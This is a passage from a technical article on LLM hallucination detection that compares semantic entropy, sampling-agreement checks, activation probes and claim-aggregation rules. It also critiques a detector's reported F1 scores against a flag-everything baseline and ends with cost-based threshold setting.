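Suppose the chatbot answers the question about Hsu ten times. Six answers have Hsu voting against the plan, three have Hsu voting in favor and one has Hsu absent. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

| Ten answers to the same question | Semantic entropy |
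|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.33 |
| Split 6/3/1 | 0.90 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Grouping answers by meaning solves the problem with wording, since "opposed" and "voted against" count as the same answer. But the two-way test is strict, so an extra detail can start a new group. "Hsu voted against it on Tuesday" entails "Hsu voted against it", but not the reverse. High entropy also isn't always a sign of error. If the user asks for the name of any council member, ten different answers could all be right.

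Long answers need a different grouping, because two biographies almost never entail each other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore tests one claim at a time. It samples 25 new answers and groups them by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. The entropy is 0 even if all 25 answers contradict the claim, whereas SelfCheckGPT would give the same claim close to its highest score.

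### Ten identical wrong answers

Now suppose the model answers all ten times that Hsu voted in favor, which is false. The answers form one group with a share of 1, and log 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would also give 0, because the formula doesn't depend on how Hsu voted. SelfCheckGPT misses the error too, since none of the new answers contradicts the first. Low semantic entropy shows only that the model's answers are stable, although *HalluScan* (2026) describes it as "suggesting factual grounding".

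Checking whether sampled answers agree misses errors that the model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and about 12% of the model's hallucinations on SQuAD were identical all ten times. In *The Alignment Paradox*, more than 68% of confident errors persisted across ten samples, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.535 and 0.516 on the two models' confident answers, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

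*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that took fifteen samples per question and separated errors that varied across samples from errors that were the same every time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the constant ones. A score below 0.5 is plausible for constant errors because correct answers sometimes vary a little, while these errors by definition never do.

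Common misconceptions are a natural source of stable errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong. Average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. Larger models also make stable errors. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed (Ding, 2026, cited in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*). Agreement is easier on multiple-choice questions, and some of it came from the position of the options rather than their content.

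### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Two papers from autumn 2026 measured how common each kind of error is. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. It counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained the correct one. It called the error a *Ghost* if more than half of the answers agreed, and *Flickering* otherwise. In one Ghost, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but Noto plays football.

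Ghosts made up most of the errors for three of the models, but their share depends on what counts as the same answer. The main analysis compared the words in the answers, and a second analysis checked whether each answer entailed the other.

| Model | Ghosts, comparing words | Ghosts, using entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
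| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |

The labels also count some refusals as errors. One published example of a Ghost is a Llama response that stated three times that it could not determine which cathedral the question meant.

Darshan and colleagues then measured how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and question sets.

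| Signal | Ghost | Flickering |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the short answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Different words in the full responses | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 |
| Distance between the responses' embeddings | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 |
| How a single response took shape | 0.60–0.79 | 0.64–0.89 |

The comparison in the first row is partly circular, because agreement between the short answers also defines the two kinds of error. The next two rows do not reuse that calculation, and their gap is smaller but still positive for every model and question set. The last row uses only one response at a time. It covers LLaDA and Dream, diffusion models that begin with hidden tokens and fill them in over many steps, so a detector can track when each token became fixed. The gap in this row was statistically significant in four of six tests. Ghosts are therefore harder to detect than Flickering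 errors, but they can still be detected.

The kind of error depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated one answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Asking a second model might therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling from one model misses.

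Kim and colleagues vary the prompt as well as the sample. They rephrase a question without adding hints, and also change the instructions and the sampling settings. Each wrong answer then falls into one of three categories:

- *semantic illusion*, if at least one variation produces the correct answer;
- *expressed uncertainty*, if none does but the model expresses doubt at least once;
- *confabulation*, if the model gives a wrong answer without expressing doubt every time.

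A confabulation stays wrong across phrasings, but the wrong answer can change, so it isn't quite the same as a Ghost. The term is also confusing because papers on semantic entropy use "confabulation" for the errors that entropy can detect, which are the ones that vary. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it this way.

Kim and colleagues labeled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B twice, with and without an instruction that allowed the model to answer "I don't know". They then tested seven detectors based on uncertainty.

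| Category | Share of errors | Miss rate | Share, "I don't know" allowed | Miss rate, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

When models were allowed to answer "I don't know", most confabulations became expressions of uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the few that remained. They were best at flagging expressed uncertainty, which often needs no detector because the user can read the doubt in the answer. Detectors based on internal activations did better on confabulations than those based on stated confidence or agreement, but this comparison used groups of only two to four methods, and miss rates varied widely between methods.

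### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A classifier can learn which patterns of activations tend to accompany wrong answers. Azaria and Mitchell introduced this kind of hallucination detector in 2023 with SAPLMA, which they trained on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventions. The usual procedure has four steps:

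1. Collect answers from a model and label each one correct or wrong.
2. Record the activations from one layer and average them over the tokens in the answer. This gives one list of numbers, h.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from h.
4. Apply the classifier to the activations of new answers.

The simplest classifier, a *linear probe*, learns a weight for each number in h:

P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

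The list h has 2,048 numbers for the smallest model in *Grounding Probes* (2026) and 5,120 for the largest, so the calculation takes less than a millisecond once the activations are available. A linear probe can use only information that the activations already contain in a simple form. SAPLMA uses a small neural network, which can find more complicated patterns but makes it harder to distinguish what the model represented from what the classifier computed.

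Later methods change the input or the training signal. MIND adds the activations of the last token, and PRISM adds a prompt meant to bring out differences between true and false text. ICR Probe tracks how activations and attention change from layer to layer. Semantic entropy probes are trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling, but like semantic entropy itself, they miss errors that the model repeats from sample to sample.

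### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because the original tests used different models and questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and PARALLAX are separate re-tests of such methods. OpenHalDet tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Eight of the datasets cover question answering in several forms, and the rest cover answers from retrieved documents, summarization, mathematics, science problems, code, calls to software tools, and reading questions in several languages. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer by comparing it with reference answers, and the scores leave out answers in which the tested model admitted that it didn't know. OpenHalDet counts a faulty program or tool call as a hallucination, which is a broader definition than most.

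The table gives the AUROC of seven detectors, averaged over four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Needs | Questions | Summaries | Math | Code | Tool calls | All 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | Text of several answers | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
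| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and their probabilities | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | Activations and labeled answers | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| ICR Probe | Activations, attention and labeled answers | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

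Trained classifiers ranked first fairly consistently. SAPLMA, MIND or PRISM had the highest score for each of the four smaller models on question answering, retrieved documents, science problems and tool calls. Trained classifiers also led on all seven datasets that Li, Fang and colleagues tried with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although two of the leads were under one point. Perplexity had a higher overall average than semantic entropy for all four smaller models.

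Other rankings changed with the task. Self-evaluation was best on code for two of the models, while SelfCheckGPT was best on summaries for one model and on multilingual questions for another. No detector reached 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models. Detectors that use activations don't always score well, as ICR Probe shows. On the smallest model, the average score was 0.661 for text-only detectors, 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.659 for those that use activations.

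The comparison favors the trained classifiers because they learned from labeled answers to questions in the same dataset, while perplexity and the sampling methods did not. MIND in its original form can train without correctness labels, but Li, Fang and colleagues trained it on labels too. They also used the test answers to choose whether a high or low score from each detector signals an error. A detector that ranks answers backwards therefore still gets at least 0.5, which makes the weakest results look slightly better than they are. A detector called HaloScope has identical results for two different Llama models on nine datasets, which looks like a copying error.

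OpenHalDet calculates semantic entropy from only five sampled answers and weights each by its probability. Long answers can differ so much in probability that one receives nearly all the weight, which would push the entropy towards 0 even if the answers differed in meaning. This may explain part of semantic entropy's low score on math.

Sampling is also much slower. On one GPU, scoring up to 100 answers took 4.5 seconds with perplexity, 4.6 with SAPLMA and 444 with semantic entropy.

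### New subjects and new models

A classifier that works on answers like those in its training data may fail on others. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval question answering. In OpenHalDet, where each model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions, the classifier SAPLMA scored between 0.68 and 0.86. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's original false answers, so a near-perfect score on them could partly come from detecting ChatGPT's style.

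Direct tests of whether detectors transfer to new data have had discouraging results. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that linear probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to random outside their training data, even on question-answering tasks with a similar structure. The elaborate detectors had no clear advantage over the linear probes. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers in six subject areas and tested each in all six. In all five models tested, the neurons associated with hallucination differed from one area to another.

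Some methods' performance drops less on new data. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.66 on unseen datasets, but the method averaged only 0.59 in OpenHalDet, even though it had training data from every dataset there. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a method based on the model's confidence transferred to new subjects better than a probe of the model's activations. That paper also warns that a detector can predict errors from the question alone, for example by learning which topics are difficult.

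Truth classifiers can also fail on negated statements, according to work by Levinstein and Herrmann cited in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). A classifier that had learned which names and topics tend to appear in false statements might give "Hsu voted for the plan" and "Hsu did not vote for the plan" the same label, whereas one that had learned to represent truth would give them opposite labels.

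A classifier trained on one model also can't be used directly on another, because the numbers in h have different meanings there. *Grounding Probes* avoids this by having one fixed "observer" model read every answer, whichever model wrote it, and training the classifier on the observer's activations. The method can therefore check answers from models whose activations are not available. However, the observer also reads a source passage, so the method doesn't solve the problem of checking an answer without a source.

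### Why these signals are not support

A claim is supported when there is evidence for it, and none of the signals from the answering model includes any evidence. Token probabilities measure the model's uncertainty about its next words. Agreement among repeated answers measures how stable they are. An activation classifier measures whatever separated wrong answers from right ones in its training data, which may or may not be related to truth.

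Suppose the council votes again next month and Hsu changes sides. The chatbot's answer about Hsu's current position would then be wrong, but its token probabilities, ten samples and activations would be the same as before the vote, so any detector built on them would give the same score. A detector that compares the answer with the new vote record could flag the error.

These signals are still useful warnings. If ten answers to a question with one correct answer split three ways, a developer can tell without a source that some are wrong. Ten matching answers could all be wrong too. Developers can adjust a threshold to limit the false-alarm rate under certain conditions, but even then a pass means only that the score was low. A system can therefore withhold an answer or search for evidence when entropy is high or confidence is low, and still check stable, confident answers against a source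 when an error would be serious.

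## From claim scores to one verdict

A detector that checks claims one at a time produces a list of scores, but a developer deciding whether to show, rewrite or withhold an answer needs a single verdict. The same scores can lead to different verdicts, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### Five rules on the same scores

Suppose a summary of the transit item makes five claims, and a classifier scores the item's support for each from 0 to 1 (invented numbers):

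- The council approved $4.2 million: 0.97
- The money is for light rail: 0.95
- Ortiz says the plan will cut commuting times: 0.92
- Hsu voted against the plan: 0.90
- Construction will begin next spring: 0.04

The item contains nothing about construction, so the last claim is unsupported. The table shows the results of five rules for this summary and for a longer version with five more sound claims that each score 0.95. The detector flags the summary if the combined score is below 0.5.

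| Rule | Calculation | Five claims | Ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Sum of the scores divided by n | 0.756, pass | 0.853, pass |
| Share of supported claims | Claims scoring at least 0.5, divided by n | 0.80, pass | 0.90, pass |
| Geometric mean | nth root of the product of the scores | 0.498, flag | 0.688, pass |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.04, flag | 0.04, flag |
| Veto | Flag if any claim scores below 0.5 | Flag | Flag |

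The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so one bad score lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. But adding five sound claims is still enough to raise the summary's score above the threshold, even though the error remains. Adding sound claims doesn't affect the minimum or the veto. These two rules always agree if they use the same cutoff, but the minimum also gives a graded score, so a developer can change the threshold later.

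The same claim labels can be used in several decision rules. *RefChecker* (2024) splits answers into short subject–relation–object claims and labels each as entailed, neutral or contradicted. To rank language models, it averages each label's share of claims across a model's answers. To judge a single answer, it can apply a zero-tolerance rule that gives the answer the worst label of any of its claims. In a test of seven checkers on 2,100 answers, claim-by-claim checking with this rule had a macro-F1 about 10 points higher than checking each answer whole.

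### The case for a veto

A veto, which rejects an answer if any claim is unsupported, matches the faithfulness criterion, under which four supported claims can't make up for an invented start date. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applies the same criterion to the claims left after a system filters its answer. Human labels for whole answers often follow it too. The people who labelled the QAGS news summaries judged one sentence at a time, and *TRUE* (2022), which collected 11 such datasets, counts a QAGS summary as consistent only if all its sentences are. Averaging a detector's claim scores therefore doesn't match how these labels were made.

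An average can also barely change when the most important part of an answer is wrong. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared normal answers with versions that left out the key information and versions that got it wrong. For open-ended questions, scores on one common measure, which counts an answer's key points, stayed within 6% of one another across the three versions.

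In medicine, a single wrong number can be a serious error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes 59 table rows of expert-confirmed hallucinations. The answer got a numeric limit wrong in 42.4% of these rows and misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation in another 23.7%. Only 10.2% involved a fabricated attribution. An answer with nine correct claims and one wrong limit would have a 90% share of supported claims, but a doctor could still act on the wrong limit.

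### The case for an average

If one unsupported claim is enough to reject an answer, longer answers are rejected more often at the same error rate per claim. In *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), professional annotators checked summaries of interviews and council meetings sentence by sentence, and a summary counted as inconsistent if any sentence was. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the main topics of the interviews, it made errors in 8.8% of its sentences and 22.2% of its summaries. Summaries in the collection average about 2.7 sentences, and independent errors at 8.8% per sentence would affect about 22% of summaries of that length.

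The effect is larger in long answers. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) sorted a model's answers to financial questions into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of unconfirmed claims stayed near 4%. A veto would rate the long answers much worse, although their claims were about as reliable. An answer with no claims passes any veto. By convention, *Adaptive Retrieval* counts an answer as fully supported if the system has deleted everything in it.

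A veto also ignores severity. It gives the same verdict to a summary that misstates a council member's title and to one that reverses a vote. A plain average has this fault too, since it counts every claim equally. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rated errors from 21 models on a nine-level scale and found that models with the same accuracy could differ tenfold in their rate of catastrophic errors. But an average is easy to repair with weights:

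weighted score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of claim i and wᵢ is its importance. If four supported claims each have a weight of 1 and a false one has a weight of 5, the weighted share of supported claims is 4/9, or 44%, instead of the unweighted 80%. *VetScore* (2026) applies this approach to veterinary advice, and its annotators rate how much harm each claim could do. The weights add a judgment that people can dispute, and someone has to collect them for every new subject.

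The third argument is that every score contains some error. A minimum depends entirely on whichever sentence the classifier misjudged most harshly, while in a mean some of the errors cancel out. Direct evidence comes from Laban and colleagues, who tried three ways of combining the sentence scores in the simpler version of SummaC, with a threshold chosen separately for each dataset. Average balanced accuracy was 72.1% for the mean, 69.1% for the maximum and 68.8% for the minimum. The minimum did worst even though most of the labels in those datasets mark a summary as inconsistent for a single error.

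*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on answers that mixed correct and hallucinated sentences. Taking the minimum score gave the lowest F1 of the rules tested, at 0.66. The harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to low scores but still uses all of them, gave the highest, at 0.81. Even if it is right to define an answer as unfaithful when any one claim is unsupported, taking the minimum can be a poor way to estimate faithfulness when the scores are unreliable.

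### How HallDetect combines its scores

HallDetect, the detector described earlier from Oukelmoun and colleagues, uses a geometric mean with a veto. Its procedure has four steps.

1. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home graphics card, lists the claims in the answer. The prompt tells it to copy each claim exactly, even if the claim looks wrong, because a model that quietly corrected a mistake would hide it from the later steps. The list can hold ten claims, or four per sentence if that is fewer.
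2. A program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal groups of sentences. This gives up to 31 overlapping passages, from the whole document down to small pieces.
3. An entailment classifier with 435 million parameters compares every claim with every passage, which takes up to 310 comparisons for ten claims. The highest entailment and contradiction probabilities for a claim, which give its score, may come from different passages.
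4. The result for the answer is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores, or 1 if the veto applies. HallDetect flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

As a formula, with k for a passage and c for a claim:

score(c) = max over k of P(entailment | k, c) − max over k of P(contradiction | k, c)

result = 1 − (score(c₁) × … × score(cₙ))^(1/n) if every score is above 0, and 1 otherwise

Oukelmoun and colleagues demonstrate the rule on a longer version of the transit story. Its eight sentences give 15 different passages: the full text, two halves, four pairs and eight single sentences. The answer under test makes three claims: the council approved $4.2 million for a longer light-rail line, Mayor Ortiz opposed it, and the new stations will have underground parking.

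The probabilities in the example illustrate how the method is supposed to behave and do not come from an actual run.

| Claim | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved $4.2 million for a longer line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| Ortiz was against it. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

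Two scores are negative, so the result is 1 and the detector flags the answer. The detector also keeps the passage each probability is based on, so a reviewer can see that the second claim conflicts with the sentence where the mayor predicts shorter commutes, without rereading the article.

### What the cutoff at zero does

Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the veto as a response to one "confidently contradicted" claim, but the formula triggers it whenever a claim's contradiction probability exceeds its entailment probability, by any margin. The parking claim would have flagged the answer by itself, with a contradiction probability of only 0.21. That probability came from a sentence about the plan leaving bus routes unchanged, which has no bearing on parking. The flag is still correct, because the source doesn't support the claim.

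When a source does not address a claim, both probabilities are small and the sign of their difference is close to random. The result can depend heavily on that sign. The table shows answers in which every claim but one scores 0.95.

| Claims at 0.95 | Result if the last claim scores +0.02 | Result if it scores −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86, flag | 1, flag |
| 5 | 0.501, flag | 1, flag |
| 6 | 0.45, pass | 1, flag |
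| 9 | 0.35, pass | 1, flag |

In short answers, the sign of a claim score near zero doesn't change the verdict, because the geometric mean is low enough to flag the answer either way. In answers with seven or more claims, a drop of 0.04 in one score, from just above zero to just below it, turns a clear pass into the highest possible hallucination score. The rule therefore catches unsupported claims that score below zero, but in longer answers it can miss those that score just above it. Flagging any answer whose lowest claim score is under, say, 0.3 would catch both.

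HallDetect also scores only the first ten claims, so an answer whose only error is in the eleventh passes if the first ten are well supported. A typical FActScore biography has 26 claims or more, and HallDetect would check fewer than 40% of them. However, the limit also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

### How false alarms compound

Under a veto, a sound answer passes only if every one of its claims does. If the detector wrongly fails a share a of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate for sound answers with n claims is

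1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| Claims in the answer | 1% per claim | 5% per claim | 10% per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |

If one flagged claim is enough to flag an answer and mistakes are independent, a classifier that correctly accepts 95% of sound claims would flag 40% of sound ten-claim answers. To keep that rate down to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound claims. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, since an answer with one awkward paraphrase often has more. Clustering lowers the rate for whole answers, but that rate usually stays well above the rate for single claims.

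False alarms also make recall look better than it is. Suppose an answer has nine sound claims and one false one, and the detector misses 30% of false claims. With no false alarms, it would catch 70% of such answers. With a 5% false-alarm rate per claim, the answer passes only if the detector misses the false claim and accepts all nine sound ones, and the probability of that is 0.3 × 0.95⁹ = 0.19. Recall rises to 81%, but the extra 11 points come from answers in which the detector flagged only sound claims, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the highlighted text. The test sets for HallDetect have no labels that match its claims, so its published recall can't be split into answers caught by flagging the false claim and answers caught only by false alarms.

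In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured how detectors' errors on sentences compound into larger errors on whole summaries, using TofuEval's interview summaries. Human annotators marked 19–20% of the sentences and 38–49% of the summaries as unsupported, depending on which model wrote them. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck flagged more, 30–36% of the sentences and 59–79% of the summaries. Under-flagging also compounds. GPT-4 Turbo flagged only 6–13% of the sentences, and its rate for whole summaries was up to 30 percentage points below the human rate, about twice its largest shortfall for sentences.

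Splitting the source into passages can add false alarms. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on full documents and on chunks of about 500 tokens. In the chunked run, a claim passed if any one chunk supported it.

| TofuEval sentences | False alarms, full document | False alarms, chunks | Misses, full document | Misses, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 8.4% | 16.2% | 47.5% | 39.8% |
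| Council meetings | 9.4% | 18.0% | 36.3% | 30.4% |

Chunking nearly doubled the false alarms, largely because some claims combine facts from distant parts of a document. HallDetect also includes the whole document as a passage, which should help, but the classifier cuts off any text beyond its input limit.

HallDetect's method also looks for the highest contradiction score among all the passages, which adds a risk that MiniCheck's method doesn't have. If the classifier found a false contradiction in 1% of passages, independently, it would find at least one among 31 passages 27% of the time. The passages overlap, so the true figure should be lower, and a false contradiction matters only if its score exceeds the claim's best entailment score. A close copy of a source sentence is therefore fairly safe, but a loose paraphrase with an entailment probability of 0.5 is not. For example, the longer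 transit article also mentions $800,000 for accessibility upgrades. A classifier given only that sentence might label it as contradicting a claim that the council had set aside $4.2 million.

One remedy is to count a contradiction only when two of the models that read the claim find it, as Hobbs and Hinson's checker, GauntletScore, does. If two models each wrongly failed 5% of sound claims, and their errors were independent, both would fail only 0.25%, and the false-alarm rate for ten-claim answers would drop from 40% to 2.5%. Models make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, and the rule also discards any true contradiction that only one model detects.

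The cardiology study gives some support to using agreement. Its automatic checker raised 606 flags across four versions of a question-answering system, of which 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were checker errors. Rows flagged in all four versions were true hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for rows flagged in only one.

### HallDetect's results against flagging everything

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on news summaries (QAGS), dialogue summaries (TofuEval), deliberately altered summaries (FalseSum) and answers to biomedical questions (PubMedQA). They ran each test with three language models in turn as the claim splitter and reported F1 for the hallucinated class.

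These scores need a baseline. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is

2b / (1 + b)

Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the answers are hallucinated. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier is uninformative and gives every example the same score, flagging everything maximizes its expected F1. A detector can therefore score above 0.6 on a balanced test set without being able to tell hallucinated answers from supported ones.

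The class balance comes from other papers, because the HallDetect paper doesn't report it:

- *TRUE* lists 235 QAGS news summaries, of which 48.1% are consistent, so b is 51.9%.
- Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, generated equal numbers of sound and false summaries, so b is 50%.
- For TofuEval, b depends on the unit. Between 30% and 46% of summaries contain an error on average, depending on the source and topic, but Hobbs and Hinson's counts for the test sentences put the rate at 21.5%.
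- *PubMedQA* (2019) labels its questions "yes" (55.2%), "no" (33.8%) or "maybe" (11.0%). These are answers to research questions, not hallucination labels, and Oukelmoun and colleagues don't explain how they converted them. The base rate is therefore unknown.

Only the lower TofuEval figure fits HallDetect's results. A detector can't flag more answers than there are, so b, the share of answers that are unsupported, can't exceed precision divided by recall. With Llama as the splitter, that limit is 0.212/0.947, or 22%. The paper describes its labels as covering whole responses, but they may cover single sentences.

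The last column below estimates the false-alarm rate as b/(1 − b) × R × (1 − P)/P, where P is the published precision and R is the published recall.

| Test set | Splitter | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of flagging everything | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Mistral | 0.627 | 0.970 | 0.762 | 0.683 | 62% |
| QAGS | Llama | 0.580 | 1.000 | 0.734 | 0.683 | 78% |
| QAGS | Gemma | 0.643 | 0.961 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 58% |
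| FalseSum | Mistral | 0.623 | 0.864 | 0.724 | 0.667 | 52% |
| FalseSum | Llama | 0.533 | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 81% |
| FalseSum | Gemma | 0.593 | 0.952 | 0.731 | 0.667 | 65% |
| TofuEval | Mistral | 0.224 | 0.944 | 0.362 | 0.354 | 90% |
| TofuEval | Llama | 0.212 | 0.947 | 0.346 | 0.354 | 96% |
| TofuEval | Gemma | 0.209 | 0.818 | 0.333 | 0.354 | 85% |
| PubMedQA | Mistral | 0.305 | 0.893 | 0.455 | Unknown | Unknown |
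| PubMedQA | Llama | 0.512 | 0.977 | 0.672 | Unknown | Unknown |
| PubMedQA | Gemma | 0.467 | 0.980 | 0.632 | Unknown | Unknown |

On QAGS, HallDetect scores 5 to 9 points higher than flagging every summary. It catches nearly all the hallucinated summaries but probably flags more than half of the sound ones. On TofuEval, it does no better than flagging everything, and its estimated false-alarm rate is about as high as its recall. Oukelmoun and colleagues call their method's advantage over other methods on TofuEval modest and not sufficient in practice. On PubMedQA with Mistral, HallDetect beats flagging everything only if fewer than about 29% of the answers were hallucinated.

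Most of the false alarms on FalseSum must come from the splitting or the claim scores rather than from compounding. FalseSum summaries are single sentences, so HallDetect extracts at most four claims from each. Even with four independent claims, an answer-level false-alarm rate of 52% would require a rate of about 17% per claim. According to Oukelmoun and colleagues, one likely cause is that claims with unresolved pronouns produce false contradictions.

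The paper reports that HallDetect outperformed methods with similar computing needs on all four test sets except PubMedQA. The next-best method on QAGS compares the answer with five newly generated summaries. With Llama, it had a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 0.983, so it must have flagged about 97% of the answers, yet its F1 was still 0.686. Another baseline gives the entailment classifier the whole document and the whole answer at once. Its F1 was only 0.638, below the score for flagging everything, but its precision was 0.833. Its balanced accuracy can be calculated as about 70%, roughly the same as HallDetect's best result of 69%. HallDetect's clear lead on QAGS therefore depends on using F1, which rewards frequent flagging when half the answers are hallucinated.

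All these comparisons are approximate, because the paper gives no sample sizes and some of its figures don't fit the standard datasets. One baseline has a recall of 0.997 on QAGS, which requires at least 286 hallucinated answers, but the usual version has only 235 summaries. On FalseSum, another result implies that in at least one run, at most 46.7% of the answers were hallucinated. Flagging every answer in that run would have scored at most 0.637, so HallDetect's lead may be larger than the table suggests. On TofuEval with Gemma, the recalls of three methods match 5, 9 and 10 out of 11. If the sample contained only 11 hallucinated answers, HallDetect's recall of 0.818 could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

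Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They didn't compare HallDetect with *MiniCheck*, the most similar existing system, and they call that comparison the most important next experiment. They also didn't test splitting the answer and dividing the source separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes. They used a single threshold of 0.5, reported no AUROC or precision–recall curve, and ran each test once.

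They didn't test the aggregation rule on its own either, so we can't tell from the results whether the veto helps. Testing it would need no further classifier runs. The same claim scores could be aggregated separately by a mean, a minimum and a geometric mean without the cutoff, each with its own threshold, as Laban and colleagues did for SummaC.

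## Setting the threshold when misses and false alarms cost different amounts

HallDetect flags an answer when its score reaches 0.5. For a detector that returns a calibrated probability, 0.5 is the right threshold only if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. The harms are often unequal. A wrong drug dose that reaches a patient can do far more damage than a needless warning, while a chatbot that keeps withholding correct opening hours annoys its users. If a developer can estimate roughly how much harm each error does, a simple rule gives the threshold. If not, the developer can set a maximum rate for one error and accept the resulting rate of the other.

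### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an answer is hallucinated, C_miss the cost of passing a hallucinated answer and C_FA the cost of flagging a sound one. Suppose correct verdicts cost nothing. Passing the answer then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the rule:

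flag if p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of the threshold rule that also allows correct verdicts to have costs. If correct verdicts cost nothing and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The rule then flags an answer with a 15% chance of being hallucinated, even though the answer is probably sound, because passing it costs 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 on average and flagging it costs 0.85.

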